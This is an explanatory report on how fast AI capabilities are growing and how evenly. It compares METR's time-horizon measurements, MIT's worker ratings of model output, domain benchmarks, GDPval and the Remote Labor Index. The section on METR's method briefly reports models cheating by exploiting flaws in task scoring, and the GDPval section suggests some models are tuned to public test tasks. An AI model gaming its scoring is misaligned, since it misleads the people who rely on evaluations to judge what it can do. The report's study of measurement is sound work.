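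Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them may be unreliable. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of the change in the value of their work due to AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, an experiment can instead give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing model further). The researchers randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models.

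People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure counts only the hours people spent working, not the time the AI ran on its own. It also compares two models, so it does not measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

METR's pilot used a fixed task, which solves two problems of the developer trials. Participants cannot hold back the tasks that suit AI best, and their results are directly comparable. However, the pilot has so far measured growth on only one task, making a script run faster, which has a clear score because anyone can time the script. An experiment to test whether growth is uneven would need to compare the same two models on several quite different tasks, such as speeding up code, writing a legal brief and planning a study. If the newer model gave a speed-up of about 1.8 on all of them, that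 would suggest even growth. METR's pilot shows that such an experiment is feasible.

### From wrong answers to poor taste

AI failures from 2023 are a poor guide to what newer models get wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. None of these studies repeats the consultant experiment with a 2026 model, so the best descriptions of the change are informal.

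In June 2026, after trying Fable 5 before its release, Mollick (2026) reported a "general improvement across the board on every task" in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, which sounds like even growth. By November, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) still found the levels uneven across tasks. He judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines for this purpose as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He still sees important gaps, but they are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts.

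Mollick's clearest example is a website about a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 did the research, writing, design and code, and covered all 35 major works on Auden's list. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without accounting for what Auden had written about them.

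The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had identified none of them itself. Mollick isn't sure whether to call this a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste, or his own failure to explain what he wanted.

In another test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if a team of business students had produced it. He did not test whether the model could run the business, and he doubts it could without some human help. By his account, the model can plan such a business but may still be unable to do the daily work of sales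 and marketing.

This one expert's account is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Mollick chose the tasks, knew which model he was using, and had no comparison group. He also co-wrote the paper that introduced the jagged frontier, so he may be quick to see jaggedness. A test at the research group Epoch AI supports the view that gaps remain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

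If Mollick is right about the kind of gap that remains, repeating the 2023 experiment would be harder. The researchers could count failures on the business case because it had a right answer. To measure whether a website is dull or a reading of a poem is shallow, they would need enough knowledgeable judges that one person's taste does not decide the result.

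## Sixty thousand worker ratings of AI output

For the July 2026 version of their study, Mertens and colleagues at the MIT research group FutureTech collected 60,845 ratings of how well language models did job tasks, from people with experience in those jobs. The ratings cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models worked alone, so the ratings measure how good their output is before anyone corrects it.

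The study is also the main evidence that AI progress resembles a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI's success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer, and that newer models have improved on both short and long tasks. METR's measurements, mostly on software tasks, show a much steeper fall. Whether AI progress looks like a tide or a wave depends largely on why the two sets of results differ.

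### From job description to rating

The tasks come from O\*NET. GPT-4 estimated which of 18,786 tasks a text-only model could speed up by at least 10%, and the researchers kept those 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for each remaining task. Each scenario had to include all the information needed for an answer and require only a text response.

In one scenario, a restaurant's payment system has failed and a waiter must write three bills for a table of five, with happy-hour discounts, a gift card and separate tax rates for food and alcohol. In another, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. Raters estimated that the first task would take about five minutes and the second a week.

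The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Raters had to live in the US and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that a scenario was realistic, scored answers from five models, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. After quality checks, the researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

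Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would view it. An answer scoring 1 to 3 needs substantial or complete rework, and one scoring 4 to 6 is useful after editing. A 7 is usable without edits but only just good enough, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success, which the models achieved 60% of the time. The models matched or beat an average worker 49.7% of the time and beat one 27% of the time.

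In the restaurant task, happy hour had cut the price of a plate of calamari from $12 to $6. One poor answer listed the guests' charge for half a plate as $6, while a good answer listed it as $3.

### A nearly flat curve

Mertens and colleagues fit the same kind of success-duration curve as METR. For all models and tasks together, it is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

For a one-hour task, log₁₀(60) is about 1.78, so the log-odds of success are 1.02 − 0.48 = 0.54, or a 63% chance. For a ten-hour task, the log-odds are 0.54 − 0.27 = 0.27, or a 57% chance. The chance falls to 50% when tasks take about 100 hours.

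When Mertens and colleagues analyzed METR's data, they found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep. METR's published results imply a slope of about 2. The table shows what each slope would mean for a model that succeeds on 63% of one-hour tasks.

| Time the task takes a person | Slope 0.27 (MIT) | Slope 1.08 (METR's data, MIT's estimate) | Slope 2 (implied by METR's results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% | 93% |
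| 1 hour | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% | 19% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% | 3% |

With the MIT slope, a task's length barely predicts whether AI will do it well, while with either of the steeper slopes a manager could use length as a rough guide to what to hand over. A flat curve therefore doesn't make performance predictable. If AI succeeds on 57% of ten-hour tasks and 63% of one-hour tasks, something other than length must explain most of the failures, and workers may find it hard to tell in advance which tasks AI will fail.

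### Pooling the models

The figure of about 2 comes from the roughly fivefold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between models' 50% and 80% horizons. It means that the log-odds fall by about 0.6 each time a task's length doubles.

METR fits a separate curve to each model, while the main MIT curve pools them all. Pooling can make steep curves look flatter. Suppose two models each have a slope of 2, one with a horizon of six minutes and the other with a horizon of ten hours. Their average success rate is 74% on six-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 26% on ten-hour tasks. A single curve fitted to both would have a slope of about 1.05, roughly half the slope of either model.

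The models in METR's original data ranged from GPT-2, with a two-second horizon, to o3, with a 110-minute horizon. Mertens and colleagues give few details of how they calculated 1.08, but if they pooled those models, that alone could explain why their figure is so much lower than 2.

Pooling does not explain why the MIT curve is flat, however. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their 41 models one at a time, and few of those curves were much steeper than the pooled one. The slopes for single models are therefore about 2 and 0.3, a wider disagreement than the one Mertens and colleagues discuss.

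METR's curves, like MIT's, seem to shift roughly in parallel as models improve. In a note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) reports that giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than giving each model its own slope.

### Why METR finds a steeper fall

One of several explanations Mertens and colleagues consider is that METR's data include tasks that take people a few seconds, which AI almost always gets right, while the MIT data have few tasks that short. But removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only lowered the slope from 1.08 to 0.99.

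Errors in the raters' time estimates could also flatten the curve by mixing up long and short tasks, but the errors would have to be very large. In a simulation by Mertens and colleagues, the slope fell from 1.08 to 0.27 only when half of the estimates were off by a factor of more than 5.5. By comparison, METR calculates that 80% of its own researchers' estimates are within a factor of about 4 of the true length.

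The simulation covers only random errors, though. Raters might also consistently exaggerate how much longer the long tasks are. If tasks that seemed a hundred times longer were only ten times longer, the true slope would be 0.54 instead of 0.27, which is still well below METR's.

Mertens and colleagues think the most promising explanation is that the tasks themselves differ. METR's tasks tend to have definite answers, such as finding a subtle bug, while many workplace tasks can be done acceptably in several ways. In their simple model of why this might matter, a task contains a chain of linked steps, and a serious mistake at any step ruins the result. The number of steps grows with the task's length raised to some power γ. The slope of the curve is then γ/σ, where σ measures how much the number of steps an AI can complete varies between attempts.

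If σ were the same in both studies, the difference in slopes would come entirely from γ. In that case, if a METR task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many linked steps, an MIT task that takes ten times as long would have only about 1.4 times as many.

This fits the leadership program quite well. A person might spend a week on it because it has many parts, but a weak paragraph about coaching does not make the budget wrong. In a long programming task, by contrast, an early mistake can break everything built on it.

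Subject matter alone can't be the reason, because computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT study have a slope of 0.29, almost the same as the overall figure, even though their tasks should be the most like METR's. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs with real prices. Price should be a reasonable stand-in for hours of work, and METR does not know why it didn't correlate with success.

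### Long tasks with short answers

The format of the MIT tasks may matter more than their subject. The instructions to GPT-5 limited each scenario to 150 words and required that a good answer fit within three pages. The researchers then told the models to answer in at most 700 words. The models could not open files, use software or ask anyone a question. METR's long tasks, by contrast, require an AI to take many actions and produce something that passes a test.

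Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit, if anything, makes their curve too steep, since it should hurt long tasks most. They add that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained them. But the models were given the limit and presumably produced shorter answers because of it.

The limit could also have the opposite effect. A week of work on a leadership program would normally include talking to managers, finding out what the union will accept and revising the plan. If the scenario supplies the facts and asks for 700 words, most of that work is unnecessary. The rater may still estimate that the task takes a week, while the AI only has to write a good summary of a plan. This would flatten the curve without showing that AI can do a week's work.

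The blog post *Rising Tides*, drafted with AI help, also suggests that raters may have been more generous, or more tired, when judging longer tasks. It offers no evidence, but the idea is plausible. Nobody can check in a few minutes whether a leadership program would reduce staff turnover, though a waiter can check the arithmetic on a bill. In the consulting experiment, too, graders who did not know the right answer gave high marks to wrong recommendations written with AI.

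METR's tests may instead exaggerate how steeply AI's success falls on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that the people they hired also struggled with the longest tasks, with success rates often below 50%. They attribute many of these failures to a pay scheme that encouraged people to give up on hard tasks. Even so, AI's success may fall steeply partly because the longer tasks are hard for everyone. The MIT study can't settle this because its raters didn't score any human-written answers.

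The two curves probably describe different abilities. The MIT results are good evidence that AI's first written answer to a well-described problem is nearly as likely to be acceptable for big problems as for small ones. They are much weaker evidence about work with many steps that depend on earlier ones, which METR measures more directly.

### How fast the tide is rising

The best models available in the second quarter of 2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was just over 70%. In the fitted trend, the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year at every task length, so the odds grow by about half each year. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope over time.

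Comparing all 25 models from 2025 with all 16 older ones gives a similar result. The fitted success rate rose from about 58% to 66% on one-hour tasks and from 51% to 60% on ten-hour tasks. These nearly equal gains are the study's main evidence that growth has been even across task lengths.

Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat smaller ones by about 10 percentage points on five-minute tasks, but by less than 5 points on hundred-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine smaller pieces of work. Size alone would not provide this training, but newer training methods might.

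The paper also reports that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's seven months. The short doubling time is mostly a result of the flat curve, because the figure comes from dividing the yearly gain by the slope. For the best models the slope is 0.31, so a yearly gain of 0.41 offsets a roughly 22-fold increase in task length. With the same gain, the doubling time would be 9.5 months if the slope were 1.08 and about 18 months if it were 2. AI would be improving at the same rate on one-hour tasks in all three cases.

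A flat curve also puts the 50% and 80% horizons far apart. Extending the MIT trend line gives the best models of late 2025 a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, which is far longer than almost any task in the survey. The same models' 80% horizon was under five minutes. METR estimates a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, one of those models.

Measured by success rates, progress was slower in the MIT study than in METR's. With a slope of 2, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the odds of success by about 2.8 a year, compared with 1.5 in the MIT data. Kwa and colleagues also report that success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, or about 17 points a year. Mertens and colleagues find gains of 8 to 10 points a year.

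So growth may have been uneven, with AI improving faster on software tests than on everyday written work. The evidence is only suggestive, because the studies cover different periods and score success differently. Noisy ratings could also hide progress. If some raters' verdicts had little to do with the quality of the answer, they would shrink both the yearly gain and the slope. Because the doubling time is a ratio of the two, it would be distorted less than the success rates.

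### Uneven levels across jobs

A rising tide, as Mertens and colleagues use the term, can still leave AI better at some kinds of work than others. Here are five of the 22 groups of jobs in their study.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | Not clearly different from 0 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 0.14 |
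| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 0.29 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | Not clearly different from 0 |

Installation and repair had the highest success rate, 19 points above legal work, which had the lowest. On the overall curve, a task would have to become about a thousand times longer for the success rate to fall that far, but the average legal task was only twice as long as the average repair task.

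The high score for repair work covers only things like written instructions and plans, because the researchers removed mainly physical tasks. The low legal score may partly reflect strict judges, since legal and repair answers were rated by people with experience in those fields. It also comes from only 600 ratings, a tenth as many as for management. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence of level unevenness, but the exact ranking of job families is less reliable.

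AI's improvement looks much more even across job families than its level of performance does. When Mertens and colleagues compared older and newer models on the same tasks, performance improved by a similar amount in all but a few families. A gap in levels at one date cannot show that rates of improvement differ, although Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, takes the gap between legal and repair work as a sign that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations.

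Mertens told Murray that gradual change gives people time to adapt. He compared sudden change to a crashing wave that knocks a few people over, and the change found in the study to water rising around everyone. But according to the paper, workers can't escape by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently does badly, because AI is getting better at those too.

AI's average performance can improve gradually even when its performance on a particular worker's tasks jumps. For example, an older model might always do 51 of 100 ten-hour tasks well and always fail at the other 49, while a newer model always does the same 51 and nine more well. The average rises by only nine points, but for anyone whose job consists of one of those nine tasks, AI goes from useless to reliable in a single release.

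The MIT data can't show how common this is. Each scenario went to five models, and each model answered it once, so the data can't distinguish tasks a model always gets right from tasks it gets right half the time. When METR ran a model on the same task repeatedly, it usually succeeded every time or failed every time, which suggests that sudden changes on single tasks may be fairly common. Most jobs combine many tasks, which would reduce the effect on a whole job. But the MIT study's smooth averages are compatible with a lot of unevenness between individual tasks.

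### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues extend their trend to 2030 by adding the same amount to the log-odds of success each year. For a ten-hour task, this raises the success rate from about 66% in late 2025 to 92% at the start of 2030. Across nearly all task lengths in the survey, they project success rates of 88% to 97%. The range is 85% to 96% if success means matching an average worker, and 78% to 91% if it means beating one.

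They describe these figures as an upper bound because they expect progress to slow. Developers may be unable to keep increasing computing power so quickly, and improvements in hardware and algorithms may become harder to find. The study includes no models released after August 2025, so it can't show whether a slowdown has begun.

METR's later measurements point to faster progress instead. METR gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, roughly five times that of GPT-5 from the previous August. That estimate is very uncertain, and it falls to about 7 hours when METR leaves out publicly available tasks. Even 7 hours would mean the horizon had doubled about every four months. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

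The MIT projection assumes that AI improves at the pace of 2024 and 2025. The pace has since increased on the tasks METR measures, so the projection is hard to treat as an upper bound. However, progress on software tasks may not carry over to legal memos or staff training plans.

A score of 97% is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often raters would accept a skilled person's answer without edits. If they accepted only 85% of skilled people's answers, AI could match those people long before it reached 97%, and it might never reach 97% however good it became.

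In Murray's article, Mertens warns against reading today's success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate. The researchers gave the models all the information they needed, which employers may find difficult or expensive to do. METR adds that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to detect. At a success rate of 92%, about one answer in twelve would need more work, and someone would have to read all twelve to find it.

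## How long a task AI can finish in different domains

The MIT ratings cover short written answers. METR's time horizons cover work with many connected steps, but nearly all of it is technical computer work, so they could reflect fast progress in programming alone. In July 2025, METR checked this by also estimating horizons in mathematics, science, computer use, driving and video. The horizons differed widely between domains but grew at similar rates in most of them.

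### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes one of the longer tasks, speeding up a trading tool, which takes human programmers about eight hours.

METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

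Each AI model attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results. Staff look for runs where the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. They then fit the success-duration curve to the scores.

METR times people who are new to each task, much like a new employee or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do what an established employee does in a day.

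### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares domains using published scores from nine existing benchmarks and the researchers' estimates of how long the tasks in each would take people. METR ran almost no new tests for the comparison.

| Domain | Benchmarks include | Time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
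| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Based on time between failures | Doubled about every 20 months |
| Video questions | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Many benchmarks provide only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. In those cases, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, about 2.

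The assumed slope strongly affects the estimate. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark where every task takes people ten minutes. Its horizon is 49 minutes with the assumed slope of 2, but it would be 22 minutes with a slope of 4 and four hours with a slope of 1. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the true slope was much steeper than 2, so the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini a much longer horizon than the detailed scores did.

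The gap between computer use and the leading domains is too large for this kind of error to explain easily. It is 40 to 100 times, so a model that could do 100-minute software tasks half the time could do computer-use tasks of only one to two and a half minutes at the same rate. The computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, test whether a model can operate ordinary programs and websites. One possible reason for the low scores is inaccurate mouse clicks, to which the OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined. But METR notes that this may not explain the low scores on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

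METR described computer use as about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. Because both horizons were growing at about the same rate, the delay and the ratio between the horizons would stay the same, but the gap in minutes would widen. For example, after a tenfold rise, horizons of 100 minutes and 2 minutes would become 1,000 minutes and 20 minutes.

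So time horizons differed greatly between domains, while their growth rates were similar in most domains, though only loosely. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold.

Driving was the clear exception. Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or roughly 1.5-fold. METR used a different method for driving, based on the average time between failures, so the comparison with software is rough. But even the slowest of the leading domains doubled more than three times as fast.

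### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best public model METR had tested had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

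Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, had already found growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure does not yet show that slowdown.

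At this pace, AI's success rate on a long task can rise quickly. If a task is ten times longer than a model's current horizon and the slope is 2, the log-odds of success are 2 × log₁₀(1/10) = −2, which is a 12% chance. A year later, the horizon has grown tenfold to match the task's length, so the log-odds are zero and the chance is 50%. After another year, the log-odds are +2 and the chance is 88%. The next table compares this with two slower rates of growth.

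| Horizon doubles every | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 7 months (METR's trend for 2019 to 2025) | 12% | 28% | 52% |
| 20 months (Tesla's driving, July 2025) | 12% | 16% | 22% |

For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the task in this example would take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Nobody has shown that the curve holds at that length. The task set METR used until this autumn had no tasks longer than 30 hours, according to a METR note on its sources of error.

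The table also shows why people in different fields may disagree about how fast AI is improving. Someone whose work is like METR's tasks could see AI go from usually failing to usually succeeding in two years. At the rate METR found for driving, the same change would take about 11 years.

### Whether computer use and driving have caught up

METR's data don't show whether domains with short horizons will catch up or stagnate. Its 2025 comparison included too few of these domains to tell, and its latest figures, from the November update, cover work relevant to AI research, not driving or everyday use of a mouse and screen.

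Based on the older figures, computer use would have had to improve roughly twice as fast as software to catch up by November 2026. In March 2025, its horizon was about one-fiftieth as long as software's, a gap of 5.6 doublings. Software gained about five more doublings over the next 20 months, so computer use would have needed to double about every two months to close the gap. This is possible, especially if one fault such as poor clicking caused most failures and developers fixed it, but nothing in METR's 2025 trend suggested such fast improvement.

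Driving probably fell further behind. At 0.6 doublings a year, its horizon would have doubled once over those 20 months.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In July 2025, METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. That cutoff is equivalent to a slope of 0.83 in the log-odds of failure for each tenfold increase in task length. The MIT worker ratings, with a slope of about 0.3, would have fallen well below it.

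Questions about videos failed the test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes, and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 16 hours, while no model of that period had reached one hour on software tasks. This does not mean that AI was 16 times better at video than at programming.

To check whether long videos just contain more irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions labeled with how much of the video someone needs to see to find the answer. The model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time the length of the needed footage doubled, and the result is consistent with no fall.

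METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question affects its difficulty more than the length of the video does. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only two or three scenes. The test also measured video length rather than the time a person needs to answer, which can be shorter because people can skip ahead. METR found no data on how long people take, so human time might predict difficulty better than video length does.

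The relationship between task length and success can also fade within a benchmark as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, weaker models did worse on questions that take people longer, while the strongest models did about equally well on short and long ones. The strongest models' few remaining failures had some other cause, so a percentage score describes their performance better than a time horizon does.

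### How reliable the hours are

The human times behind the 2025 comparison vary widely in quality. For OSWorld, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations, adjusted because people completed only 72% of the tasks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself. For a mock version of AIME, a US math contest, he estimated how a contestant should divide three hours among 15 questions, based on his own experience of taking it. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error that size would hardly affect a 50-fold gap.

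METR's own tasks have better data, but the number of hours is still uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) questions the usual method because it uses only the times of people who succeeded. Including failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than usual, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

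The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons but leaves their growth rate unchanged. The estimated growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data. If METR did this, the hardest tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

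Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. Results on very easy tasks heavily influence the standard fit and tend to make its slope too flat. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable fits lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The small number of tasks was another problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have raised its models' measured time horizon by training them on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the margin of error for the newest models, but 31 tasks is still a small sample of long technical projects.

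The most basic statistical criticism of METR's chart comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so equal jumps on the chart are not equally hard. They replaced METR's standard curve with a more flexible one, which better predicted results on tasks not used to fit it.

In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, a large difference in horizon on part of METR's chart can reflect a small difference in success rates. GPT-4 has a horizon of about four minutes, and a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length.

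The overall trend holds despite this criticism. When Nguyen and Fithian scored each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into minutes, the results followed METR's chart almost exactly. They suggest that the chart may track ability more than task length. That supports METR's finding of steady growth, but it gives less reason to take any single horizon, such as "27 hours", literally. Longer tasks could also contain another flat or unusually steep stretch. The seven-week task in the earlier example could then become feasible much sooner or later than two years from now.

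### Tasks that are easy to score

The nine benchmarks cover only some kinds of work. Researchers favor benchmarks that are cheap to run and score, which also makes the tasks suitable for reinforcement learning. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Growth on these benchmarks could therefore be faster and more even than growth across all work. METR points out that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

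There is some evidence that progress has been unusually fast on work that is easy to check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

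METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In its original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

The size of the gap between tidy tasks and real work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation implied that by September 2026 the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, so that estimate must have been about 12 minutes.

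But that extrapolation was much higher than METR's later measurement. METR's 27 hours in November was the task length at which models succeed half the time. With a slope of 2, the same models would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about five and a half hours. That figure shrinks the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work from 133-fold to about 27-fold. Some of the remaining gap may come from including requests that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. A 27-fold gap would be about half the size of the gap METR found between software and computer use in 2025, even though METR's tasks and OpenAI's work both involve technical work at a computer.

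## Two tests built from paid work

In October 2025, two groups published tests built from a much wider range of paid work than METR's tasks. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best AI system matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half the tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best system completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard.

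### A price quote and an engagement ring

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within these sectors, they picked 44 occupations that involve mainly computer work and whose workers earn the most in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks modeled on their own jobs and produced a finished piece of work for each.

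*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must send a price quote to a potential client. The AI gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and deliver an Excel file.

Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with the human expert's, without labels. The style sometimes reveals the source, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers its work or calls a tie.

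Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) mostly from finished projects they bought from freelancers on the website Upwork, at an average of $41 each. The test has 240 projects, each with a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. One project, shown in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different cut. The AI gets a photograph and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

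Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. An evaluation takes about 11 minutes on average, because evaluators can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable.

### Whether the gap has closed

When the two tests launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best GDPval score and the AI agent Manus had the best RLI score. The latest official GDPval result comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April 2026. Fable 5 ranks first in the latest RLI results, from July 2026.

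| Date | Best GDPval score | Best RLI score | Gap in percentage points | GDPval odds divided by RLI odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% | 45 | 35 |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4.2% | 70 | 65 |
| April 2026 (GDPval), July 2026 (RLI) | 84.9% | 15.8% | 69 | 30 |

The gap is much wider in percentage points than it was at launch. The gap in odds widened and then returned to roughly where it started. Over the whole period, the odds of success rose about sixfold on GDPval and sevenfold on RLI, although the RLI figure covers three more months. The two tests show extremely uneven levels of success but fairly even growth in the odds.

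However, the best scores come from different models, and the result changes when we compare models from one company. GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on RLI, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 6.3%. The odds of success rose almost ninefold on GDPval and only about fourfold on RLI, so for OpenAI's models the gap widened in both percentage points and odds. OpenAI built GDPval and may have worked harder on the kinds of office work it covers.

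GDPval scores may also overstate how well models do on new work of the same kind. Mercor, a company that builds AI tests, extended GDPval with tasks it kept private. The five models at the top of its ranking scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks but 58% to 65% on the extended test. The gap could exist because the private tasks are harder, but Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five and the highest private one, which suggests that some models had become better at the public tasks in particular.

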